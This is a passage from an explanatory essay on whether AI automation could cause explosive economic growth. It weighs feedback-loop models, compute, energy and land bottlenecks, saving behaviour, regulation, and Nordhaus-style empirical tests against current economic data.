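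Φ measures one trip around a feedback loop. If output rises by 1%, research spending rises by 1%, and with λ/β at one third the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a percent. Machines become about 1.4% better at their tasks and people 0.17% better. Better machines raise output by 0.57% for each 1% of improvement, including the extra capital that the economy accumulates. The total is 0.79% from machines and 0.17% from people, so the original 1% leads to about 0.95% more. If Φ is below one, output per person in the long run grows at

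g = Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, that is 19% a year. The economy approaches this rate very slowly, which is why growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. In the computer run Φ is about 2, so growth explodes, though Jones and Tonetti calculate that it takes about 40 years to do so.

Income can take a long time to become infinite even when Φ is well above one. The only simulation from January had Φ = 1.40. With ε = Φ − 1 = 0.40 and initial growth of 1.4%, the blow-up formula gives infinite income after 1/(0.40 × 0.014) ≈ 179 years.

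The slow run is so close to the borderline that modest changes in its parameters greatly change the result. With Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for λ/β, Φ falls to 0.72 and long-run growth falls from 19% to 2.5%. If capital's share settled at 42%, its level in 2023, Φ would be about 1.16 and growth would explode. (Jones and Tonetti derive the 36% share from the formula s = 1/(µ(1−σ)), where µ describes how steeply machines' ability falls towards the end of the task list. They list µ as 3.46, which gives 41%. The 36% follows from 3.93, which they list beside it, so the two numbers were probably swapped.) The historical record isn't precise enough to settle the long-run question, and neither 19% nor an explosion deserves much weight as a prediction.

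### How fast is fast enough

Davidson and colleagues' baseline condition assumes that no task is essential, but they find that growth can also explode when some tasks are essential, if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The formula for h gives a simple version of this condition.

Suppose that each 1% rise in AI labour automates enough tasks to cut the human share by q percent. Output cannot grow faster than the AI labour that does the automated tasks. It is also limited by the tasks humans still do, and the formula implies that this limit rises by q/(1−σ) percent for each 1% rise in AI labour.

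If q is greater than 1−σ, the human limit on output rises faster than AI labour. Output then grows in proportion to AI labour, as it would if machines did everything, even though people always have some work. At σ = 0.3, this requires the human share of tasks to shrink by at least 80% with each tenfold rise in AI labour.

If q is smaller than 1−σ, the human tasks still limit output, but less and less. Each extra 1% of AI labour raises output by q/(1−σ) percent, as in a Cobb-Douglas economy where machines do that share of the work. The baseline condition therefore still applies, with q/(1−σ) in place of the share of tasks automated.

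In the baseline, growth explodes if machines do 13% of the work in goods production and in all three kinds of research. The equivalent with essential tasks is

q > 0.13 × (1−σ)

At σ = 0.3, q has to exceed about 0.09, which means that a tenfold rise in AI labour must cut the human share of tasks by about a fifth. The required cut is about a quarter at σ = 0.1 and about a seventh at σ = 0.5. If chip research gave no returns, the baseline threshold would be 39%, and the required cut at σ = 0.3 would be nearly half.

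Effective AI labour may now be growing nearly tenfold a year, so the condition depends on whether the human share of tasks falls by something like 20% a year or continues to fall by 1.7%. To meet the condition, the share has to shrink at the faster rate in every sector, including building work and laboratory research, and keep doing so through many tenfold increases in AI labour. If AI takes over the easy tasks first, q will fall as automation proceeds. The growth rates of AI labour also come from a period when AI did very little of the economy's work and most automation used other machines.

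The same calculation explains Jones and Tonetti's 36%. In their third case, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machine work cuts the human share by 1/µ percent, or about 0.25%. Dividing by 1−σ gives 0.36. Every task in their model is essential, but capital's share of income still settles at a constant level, as in a Cobb-Douglas economy, because firms keep moving tasks to machines.

By the 13% standard, a value of 0.36 would easily be enough for an explosion, but Jones and Tonetti's slow run falls just short of one because it assumes that research improves machines less. In the slow run, a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually makes machines 1.4% better. Davidson and colleagues assume that the same rise in software and chip research makes software 1% better and chips 5% better, which together increase AI labour by 6%. If chip research doesn't keep producing such large gains,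 growth should be closer to the slow run, even if automation is fast.

### Steady growth, and whether there is a hardest task

Growth can be steady without automation accelerating, as a case in Benjamin Jones and Liu's model shows. As Jones and Tonetti describe the model, innovation both automates new tasks and improves the machines that do old ones, while people get no better at their own tasks.

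Jones and Liu estimate from industry data how many tasks machines do and how productive the machines are on average. They find that this average has hardly risen in American manufacturing since 1960. This may be compatible with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines improve several percentage points a year faster than people, because automating tasks that machines still do poorly lowers the average.

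If average machine productivity is flat and people don't improve, growth comes entirely from the falling share of tasks done by people and equals x/(1−σ). Growth of 2% a year then requires x to be 1% if σ = 0.5, or 1.4% if σ = 0.3. If x stays constant, growth can continue at 2% until people do only a tiny fraction of tasks. On this account, we should expect 150 years of automation without growth accelerating if x was constant, and that history is little evidence of what would happen if x rose.

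Korinek and Suh order tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex tasks as computing improves. In their model, whether x is constant depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the tasks that people do.

Suppose first that there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and that each tenfold increase in the complexity machines can handle leaves people with a fixed fraction, say 80%, of the remaining tasks. If computing advances at a steady pace, the human share falls at a steady rate and never reaches zero. If more of the remaining work is very complex, automation is slower and capital has more time to accumulate, so wages can rise forever.

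If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, the human share becomes zero, and wages collapse. As machines approach the limit, the human share falls by a growing percentage each year, even if computing advances no faster than before. For example, if machines did 81% of all tasks and took over another 2% of all tasks each year, x would be about 11% at first and 67% after eight years.

The finite size of the human brain is an argument for a limit on task complexity. But a task can be hard to automate for reasons other than complexity. A customer may want a human carer, or the law may require a human judge, and computing power would not remove either obstacle. Such tasks would belong to Jones and Tonetti's first case, however simple they were.

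### Simulations that start from computing

Two other simulations derive the path of automation from computing instead of extending the historical rate. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI system able to do every cognitive task, and the smaller amount needed for a system able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Spending on AI, better chips and better algorithms determine how quickly training runs grow from the smaller amount to the larger one. That growth speeds up as AI does more of the research. Davidson's central estimate is that the step from 20% to 100% takes about three years.

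On Davidson's path, the human share of cognitive tasks would fall from 80% to nothing in three years. In American business as a whole, the share of tasks that people do took 73 years to fall from 67% to 19%. Davidson counts what AI could do, and only in cognitive work, while Jones and Tonetti count what machines actually did. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. Davidson also treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so his fast path doesn't come from ignoring weak links.

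Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines a similar account of AI development with a model of the whole economy. The computing used to train AI determines how many tasks it can do, and the computing used to run it supplies the labour for those tasks. Investors decide how much to spend on each based on the growth they expect, and changing investment quickly is costly. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch's work among the studies that suggest explosive growth is possible.

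The most important input to both simulations is the relation between computing and the tasks AI can do, which nobody has measured for most of the economy. Both also assume that a finite amount of computing is enough for all the tasks they cover, so they assume Jones and Tonetti's second case from the start. In that case the main uncertainty is timing, which depends on how much more computing full automation requires. If the last 5% of tasks needed a million times as much computing as the first 95%, the end of the path would resemble the slow run for a long time.

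### Historical rates or a break

The table of growth rates supports Bayesian Investor's view that the automation rate is decisive, whereas Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because of their views on weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. At σ = 0.2, the value in the draft he criticises, AI would have to take over 24% of the tasks people still do each year to produce that growth.

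His case for such a break is that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning one task began to help them with others. Earlier machines had to be designed for each task, which produced the long tail of slow automation in Jones and Tonetti's data. Those data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the change. He also points to METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has risen quickly, and he thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. He believes robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and training data, not new insights.

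The weakest step in his argument is the extension to physical work. METR measures tasks done on a computer, where a failed attempt does little harm and an AI system can try again at once. A robot that rewires a house has to work in buildings that all differ, and some of its mistakes are dangerous. If the argument holds only for cognitive work, automation would be fast up to a point and then slow to roughly its old rate.

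Jones uses self-driving cars to illustrate how long the last stage of automation can take. Driverless cars completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver, so most of the economic gain came with the final improvements. The example also shows that the remaining situations can eventually be automated, since some cars now carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. Electricity and computers were also slow, each taking about 50 years to change the economy.

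Jones concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have been removed. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written for Conversable Economist by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees and adds organisational and political change to the possible bottlenecks. These would slow automation even where machines could do the work. Earlier technologies met similar obstacles, so the historical rate of 1.7% already includes them to some degree, and a faster technology would have to get past them sooner than electricity did.

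Repeating Jones and Tonetti's measurement would help to tell the two views apart within a few years. Machines will do about 83% of tasks in 2030 if the human share keeps falling by 1.7% a year, and about 93% if it falls by a fifth each year from 2026. The difference could take longer to appear in measured growth, because firms need time to reorganise and workers need time to move to the remaining tasks.

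## Compute, energy, land and physical limits

Machines that could do every task would still need chips, electricity and land. Investment can increase some of these inputs much faster than others. An essential input that stays fixed would limit the *level* of output, and one that grows slowly would limit the *growth rate*.

### Experiments in AI research

The first shortage could appear inside AI research, where people test ideas by running experiments on chips. Suppose AI systems did all the thinking in this research while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let those chips run more AI researchers, but they would all share the same computing for experiments. Progress would soon stall if every idea needed a large test, though the limit would matter little if careful thought could replace most experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes experimental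 computing among its possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves it out of its model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gave them 27 observations, one per laboratory per year. They assume that laboratories keep costs down, so the way each one adjusts its mix of computing and staff to relative prices reveals σ:

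ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r here is the rental price of computing. This baseline specification gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so computing and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

The frontier-experiments specification counts experiments instead of raw computing. As the best models grow, a test at nearly full size needs more computing, so Whitfill and Wu divide research computing by the computing used for training. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers does not help without more experiments.

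The two specifications can give different values of σ for the same events. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. The baseline gives σ = 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380. But if training runs have also grown 380-fold, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs 38 times as much relative to a researcher. The specification that counts experiments therefore gives σ = 0, because the number per researcher has not changed despite the change in price.

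The value of σ largely decides whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The table assumes that AI does all the thinking and that researchers' pay was a third of research costs before it did. Here r is the returns to research and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| σ between computing and researchers | Research effort with unlimited AI researchers | Software keeps accelerating if |
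|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | rises without limit | r is above 1 |
| 1 | rises without limit, but more slowly | r is above 3 |
| 0.5 | rises at most 1.5-fold | β is below zero |
| 0.1 | rises at most 5% | β is below zero |

Forethought's central estimate of r for software is 1.2, which passes the test in the first row but fails the one in the second. Passing the tests in the last two rows would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

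Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are weak, and research computing is the weakest part. They set it at one third of training computing for every laboratory in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

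This assumption weakens the frontier-experiments estimate the most, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments at one third every year. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, they should have grown together, but the laboratories hired many more people while the assumed number of experiments stayed the same. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how headcount changed with wages and training compute.

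The baseline has problems too. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training computing to a correct baseline equation should not change σ, yet it cuts σ from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks, because they calculate research computing from training computing, so the same number appears on both sides of the equation. The baseline estimate of σ falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ below one would rule out a software explosion unless ideas get easier to find.

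Computing also became cheaper throughout the period, and laboratories used more of it. If they used more because they had discovered that larger models work better, the baseline would wrongly count the increase as substitution. In the later paper, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call the findings inconclusive.

Even if experiments are essential, researchers could learn more from each one. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this multiplier constant. AI systems that were better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests would raise it, and software progress could then continue for longer on the same chips.

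### Chips and electricity in the next few years

If experiments limit AI research, progress depends on the supply of chips. The stock of chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which would quickly relieve the shortage if it continued. But Cunningham and his co-authors note that a lack of power, capital or general economic growth could slow that growth.

Capital could limit the growth of computing power within a few years. Suppose spending on AI hardware is 0.5% of world output today and computing per dollar doubles every two years. To keep the stock of computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. It would reach 20% of output, roughly the share that a rich country devotes to all investment, in a little over four years. After that, spending on chips could grow only about as fast as output, so the stock would grow much more slowly unless AI had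 already accelerated growth across the whole economy.

Electricity would become a limit at a similar date. Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's electricity, its computing grows 3.3-fold a year, and each year's chips need 30% less energy per operation than the previous year's. In five or six years, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

Electricity supply also limits the number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an Nvidia H100, the leading data-centre chip when they wrote, performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. They put the human brain at 10^15 operations a second, so one chip could run 1.6 AI workers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so each worker needs about 440 watts, while a human brain needs about 20. A billion AI workers would need 440 gigawatts, about an eighth of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations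 generate on average, and ten billion would need 4,400 gigawatts, which is more than the total.

On those chips, electricity would limit the AI workforce to roughly the size of the human one. This limit binds early, but more efficient chips would loosen it. If electricity for AI grew by only 5% a year and chips did 40% more work per unit of energy each year, the AI workforce would still grow by 47% a year, before counting any improvement in software.

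Power stations, factories and mines also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that such delays would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. They point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries and reached about 15% in its fastest years. Growth of 30% would be double that peak, and they expect AI to help with construction. China's record gives their view some support but doesn't settle the question, because China could copy technology and buy equipment from richer countries, which the world as a whole could not do.

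### Land and other fixed inputs

Land, unlike power stations, cannot be built in useful quantities. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek add an input in fixed supply to their model and give it 10% of income. This raises the share of work that machines must do to cause a growth explosion only from 13% to 14%, if that share is the same in all four sectors.

A shortage of land for producing goods hardly affects the feedback, because most of it runs through chip research. Without land, automating goods production has a weight of 1 in their condition, because labour's exponent of 0.6 is divided by the same 0.6 once capital has adjusted. If land takes 0.1 from labour's exponent, the weight becomes 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Software, chip and general research keep their weights of 1, 5 and 0.53 if they use no land. The total falls from 7.53 to 7.37, and the threshold rises from 13.3% to 13.6%. If chip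 research gave no returns, including land would raise the threshold from 39% to 42%.

This result assumes that σ between land and everything else is exactly one, so land's share of income stays at 10% however scarce it becomes. If σ is below one, land is a weak link and output has a maximum. By the formula for infinite productivity, output can rise at most tenfold at σ = 0.5 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. As output approaches its maximum, land's share of income rises towards 100%. Software and chips could still improve each other, so AI might keep getting better while the output of goods levelled off.

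The table shows the difference for an input that earns 5% of income at the start, when all other inputs grow by 30% a year.

| σ between the scarce input and the rest | Scarce input is fixed | Scarce input grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | output grows by 28.5% a year, with no ceiling | output grows by 28.8% a year |
| 0.5 | output never exceeds 20 times its starting level | output growth falls towards 5% a year |

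Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of the second kind is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and their share is not rising appreciably. Rare-earth metals, which are widely used in electronics, occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so mining companies could extract more with enough energy. Trammell and Korinek still consider it optimistic to assume that resources would not slow growth at all, so they use σ = 1 as an intermediate case.

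The steady resource share is reassuring, but it could mean either that other inputs replace resources fairly easily or that innovation has kept making resource use more efficient. If σ were 0.5 and resource efficiency had not improved, the share would have doubled whenever output doubled, as world output did between 2000 and 2019. If innovation explains the steady share, growth of 30% a year would require savings in land, metals and energy to speed up just as much. Machines that did research might achieve this, but the historical share cannot show that they would.

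### How much room is left

Some limits certainly exist but may be far away. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually stop growth, and ask whether that would happen before growth becomes explosive. About 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. Erdil and Besiroglu put the sunlight that reaches the earth at about 1,100 times human energy use, while Trammell and Korinek put the sunlight at the surface at more than 5,000 times. The table shows how long growth could continue if land and energy use rose in proportion to output, with no gains in efficiency.

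| Limit | Room above today's use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on all habitable land | 67-fold | 142 | 16 |
| All sunlight, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | 1,100-fold | 237 | 27 |
| All sunlight, Trammell and Korinek's figures | 5,000-fold | 288 | 32 |

The first row overstates the room for buildings, because nobody would build on every farm and forest. But it also ignores taller buildings and better use of space. Erdil and Besiroglu round its figure to a hundredfold and conclude that explosive growth could happen if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise would have to take less than 18 years to meet their threshold of 30% a year.

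They also use history to estimate the odds of a new bottleneck. Growth has become about 30 times faster since farming began, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower the figure after looking at land, energy and capital, and judge it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck would block explosive growth. The physical figures are better evidence than the historical estimate, which is based on only one past case.

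Software has limits too. Researchers now need about 700 times less computing than in 2019 to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some parts of the process can't improve much more. For example, if the basic routines that do arithmetic on a chip already use half its capacity, they can improve only twofold. Other parts could still improve by large factors.

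The human brain gives a rough minimum for how much more efficient AI software could become. At 10^15 operations a second, the brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, a thousandth of the 10^27 used in a training run. If software could learn as efficiently as a person, it would therefore have room for a thousandfold gain, which would take about six years at a threefold improvement each year. The estimate ignores what evolution built into the brain before birth. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason to think that the brain is as efficient as possible, so the true limit may be much higher. A thousandfold gain would have the same effect as almost six years of growth in the chip stock at its recent pace. A software explosion could therefore be fast and still stop at a finite level.

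Hardware has a better-understood limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the principle to cap how fast an AI system with limited power could improve. That cap is very high. An H100 chip uses about 2 × 10^−13 joules per operation, 60 million times the minimum for one bit. If an operation erases a hundred bits, chips could still become about 600,000 times more efficient, which would take 40 years at 40% a year. Chips that erased fewer bits per operation could improve further, but practical obstacles could stop progress much earlier.

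Waste heat could become a problem before the economy used all the available sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the earth anyway, but nuclear power adds new heat. The earth sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 2% more heat raises that temperature by about 0.5%, or a little over 1°C. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, a hundredfold rise in energy use from sources like nuclear power would add about 2% more heat, and a thousandfold rise would warm the planet by more than 10°C. This would limit an economy that did not rely on sunlight to perhaps a few hundred times today's energy use on earth. If the economy grew 30% a year without efficiency gains, it would reach that level in about 20 years.

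A well-known calculation shows that even ordinary growth must end. At 2% a year for 8,200 years, output would multiply by 1.02^8200, or about 10^70. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's. Output measures value, and the same atoms can be worth more when arranged better, but a gain of that size is hard to imagine. At 30% a year, output would reach the same level in about 620 years. The calculation shows that no growth rate can continue forever, but not whether growth will be 2% or 30% over the next few decades.

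## Saving, demand and the signs in economic data

Fast growth needs willing investors as well as land, chips and energy. Most of the models so far assume that people save a fixed share of output, but people who expect to be much richer soon might save less.

### Whether people keep saving

Economists describe the choice between spending and saving with the *Euler equation*. It says that a household with the best possible plan gains nothing by moving one more dollar of spending from this year to a later one. The saved dollar earns interest, but the household will be richer by then and an extra dollar will mean less to it. For consumption to follow such a plan, it must grow at the rate

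(i − z)/η

where i is the real interest rate (after inflation), z is people's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

Expected wealth lowers saving, because a household that expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to cut its spending today. High returns reward saving, but they also make savers richer, so the saving rate could move either way. The table applies the formula to the fully automated economy, Y = BK, where the interest rate equals B minus the share of capital that wears out each year. It assumes 5% wear, an impatience of 1% a year, and a constant B in each column.

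| η | B = 0.4 | B = 0.8 | B = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | saves 55%, grows 17% | saves 53%, grows 37% | saves 51%, grows 77% |
| 4 | saves 34%, grows 8.5% | saves 29%, grows 18.5% | saves 27%, grows 38.5% |
| 10 | saves 21%, grows 3.4% | saves 16%, grows 7.4% | saves 13%, grows 15.4% |

Better machines lower the saving rate in every row, but growth still rises because the extra output from each dollar saved outweighs the drop in saving. Trammell and Korinek show that if B keeps rising at a steady rate, growth accelerates for any constant η, because saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent it. The exception is an η that rises without limit as people get richer. In the last row, with B rising by 2% a year, η would have to roughly double each time consumption tripled to keep growth at 3.4%.

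The result applies to the long run, and too little saving could still delay an acceleration. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital, so a shift of income to capital owners might raise saving. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it. Computing hardware also wears out quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the saving rate needed for explosive growth would double to 40%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, and the Euler equation implies that people in this economy would choose to save that much if η were about 4 or lower.

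### Human services and full stomachs

Customers might want some things only from people. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. Anton Korinek expects lasting demand for people in childcare, sport and the arts, religious services, and the oversight of AI. In that case, the weak-link formula gives the size of the possible gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of today's tasks, and they put the elasticity of substitution in consumers' tastes at 0.7. Output could then rise between 2,000-fold and 20,000-fold before human services held it back. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for production, a 10% share would allow only a 27-fold rise, or 18% a year over 20 years. In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, with a 25% share and an elasticity of one third, output rises only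 eightfold. They say that this would still be explosive if it happened within a decade, but it would have to happen within eight years for growth to reach 30% a year.

They think this preference is very unlikely to block explosive growth, partly because AI systems might one day own property and buy things themselves. Trammell and Korinek are less sure how much people will spend on old-fashioned services. Motor vehicles replaced horses for most purposes, but total spending on horses has risen and fallen with taste instead of approaching zero.

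People could also come to feel they have enough. But they still want more goods nearly a century after John Maynard Keynes predicted, in 1930, that his generation's grandchildren would struggle to fill their leisure. Most people also consume far less than the richest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. If more spending came to mean almost nothing to people, η would rise sharply, which is the exception in the saving argument.

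### What GDP would miss

GDP counts goods at the prices people pay, so it mostly leaves out the benefit of free ones such as Wikipedia. The omission has been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other estimates are larger, at a few tenths of a percentage point.

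Statisticians are also slow to add new products, and their surveys may be too infrequent to catch a short burst of growth. But GDP revisions in the large rich economies have not been consistently upward. For 30% growth to be measured as 3%, the errors would have to be about a hundred times larger than those tenths of a point.

Measured GDP growth could also be slow and accurate even while much of the physical economy grew extremely fast. Because of Baumol's effect, further progress in chips adds little to GDP once people spend only a small share of their income on them. Energy use, chip production and military strength could then grow much faster than GDP.

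### Regulation and reluctance

Governments could slow AI by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or using copyright law to limit training data. Large training runs need so much hardware that officials could find them fairly easily, but it would be difficult to keep the rules effective. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halves every 9 to 16 months. If that held for AI in general, a system that needs 10^27 operations to train today would need 23 to 256 times fewer in six years, and a fixed limit would no longer cover it.

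They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but workers, machines and blueprints left anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans. To prevent explosive growth, they argue, restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, which they think is unlikely.

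If one permissive country with 4% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after about 14 years. This assumes that the country could obtain chips, minerals and energy fast enough to sustain that growth, which other governments could try to prevent.

One permissive *sector* helps less, because the regulated sectors become weak links that limit growth. Software and chip research may be an exception, since automating 17% of the work in those two fields is enough to produce explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' model.

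Even without a law, companies may also keep people in charge of important decisions if AI systems keep inventing facts or acting in ways their owners did not intend. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as another reason a share of tasks might still be done by people. They think it could plausibly block explosive growth if that share were about 25% and tasks were poor substitutes for one another, but they consider this outcome unlikely.

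### Nordhaus's tests

If an acceleration were coming, economic data should eventually show it. Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021) and applied them to the United States.

The model divides inputs into information capital, which improves rapidly, and everything else, which Nordhaus represents as labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, the model produces a Type I explosion. If it is below one, growth in output per person fades towards zero. Nordhaus simulates an elasticity of 1.25, with capital improving by 10% a year and a constant workforce. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years, and wages also soar.

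Nordhaus looks for signs of accelerating growth in both supply and demand. On the demand side, growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, spending tended to shift slightly the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards fast-improving goods could raise growth only to the rate at which those goods improve, so it would not produce a singularity.

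There are six supply-side tests. The right-hand column gives the position in 2026 according to *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that follows up Nordhaus's work.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (elasticity above one) | ambiguous | left out, hard to measure |
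| Productivity growth speeds up | no | no |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes, about 100 years to go | yes, strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | no | left out, direction unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | yes, over 100 years to go | yes, mild to strong evidence |
| Unmeasured gains appear outside information technology | no | left out, hard to measure |

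Two of the six were weakly positive. To estimate when a singularity might arrive, Nordhaus defines it as growth of 20% a year. The simulation reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes 80%. The share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would pass 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

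These dates assume that the trends continue at their old pace, but the hypothesis being tested is that they speed up. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objects that the paper relies on a small amount of fairly recent data and a very specific model of technology. The tests are better evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015 than of when one might begin.

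### The tests in 2026

The Stanford tracker follows 12 American indicators, including three of Nordhaus's tests. For each indicator, it simulates the range of values that ordinary fluctuations would produce around its 2010 level. A current value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. In May 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, three mild evidence and seven none, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

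The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before modern AI. Because the method compares them with their 2010 level and not their earlier trend, an indicator can earn the top rating by continuing an old trend. The mild evidence is more recent. The share of computers and other information-processing equipment in business equipment fell from 2000 until 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. Electricity generation is also growing slightly faster than usual.

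Another indicator of how close the economy is to machines that build machines is the share of a product's price that goes to capital across all stages of production. If half the price of a computer pays for parts and half for assembly, and capital earns 40% of the first half and 80% of the second, capital receives 60% of the price in total. At 100%, machines could reproduce without any human labour. For electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling. Trammell and Korinek likewise report that updating Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 leaves its conclusions unchanged, and they find little sign of self-reproduction in the supply chains for robots and computers.

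Nordhaus counted a falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity, but the Stanford group dropped the test because the ratio could move either way. In the Y = BK economy, the ratio is 1/B, which falls as machines improve.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes the order in which these signs usually appear with a major technology. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms adopt the technology and invest, and productivity and employment change only later. Investment is clearly rising. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology firms rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $380 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. But the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*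 (2026) finds that all the growth in investment by listed American firms came from the largest companies that are positive about AI.

Productivity is more disputed. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marks the start of a "harvest phase", when firms begin to benefit from years of reorganising around a new technology. The Stanford tracker, which compares a one-year average with past fluctuations, shows no break in productivity growth. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so one good year is weak evidence either way.

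The clearest change in employment is among young workers. In a sample of 25,000 American firms, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022, while it has grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is small, with growth of 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Some researchers attribute the drop in junior hiring to remote work, and a Danish study found it unrelated to whether a firm encourages the use of AI.

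Weak signs today do not rule out a sudden change. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a growth explosion began with the automation of research, the theory predicts very little warning in ordinary economic data.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give earlier warning because they reflect people's expectations. Rearranged, the Euler equation gives the real interest rate as z + η × (expected growth). People who expect to be much richer will lend only at high rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) formalised this argument, and the Stanford tracker includes the real interest rate for that reason.

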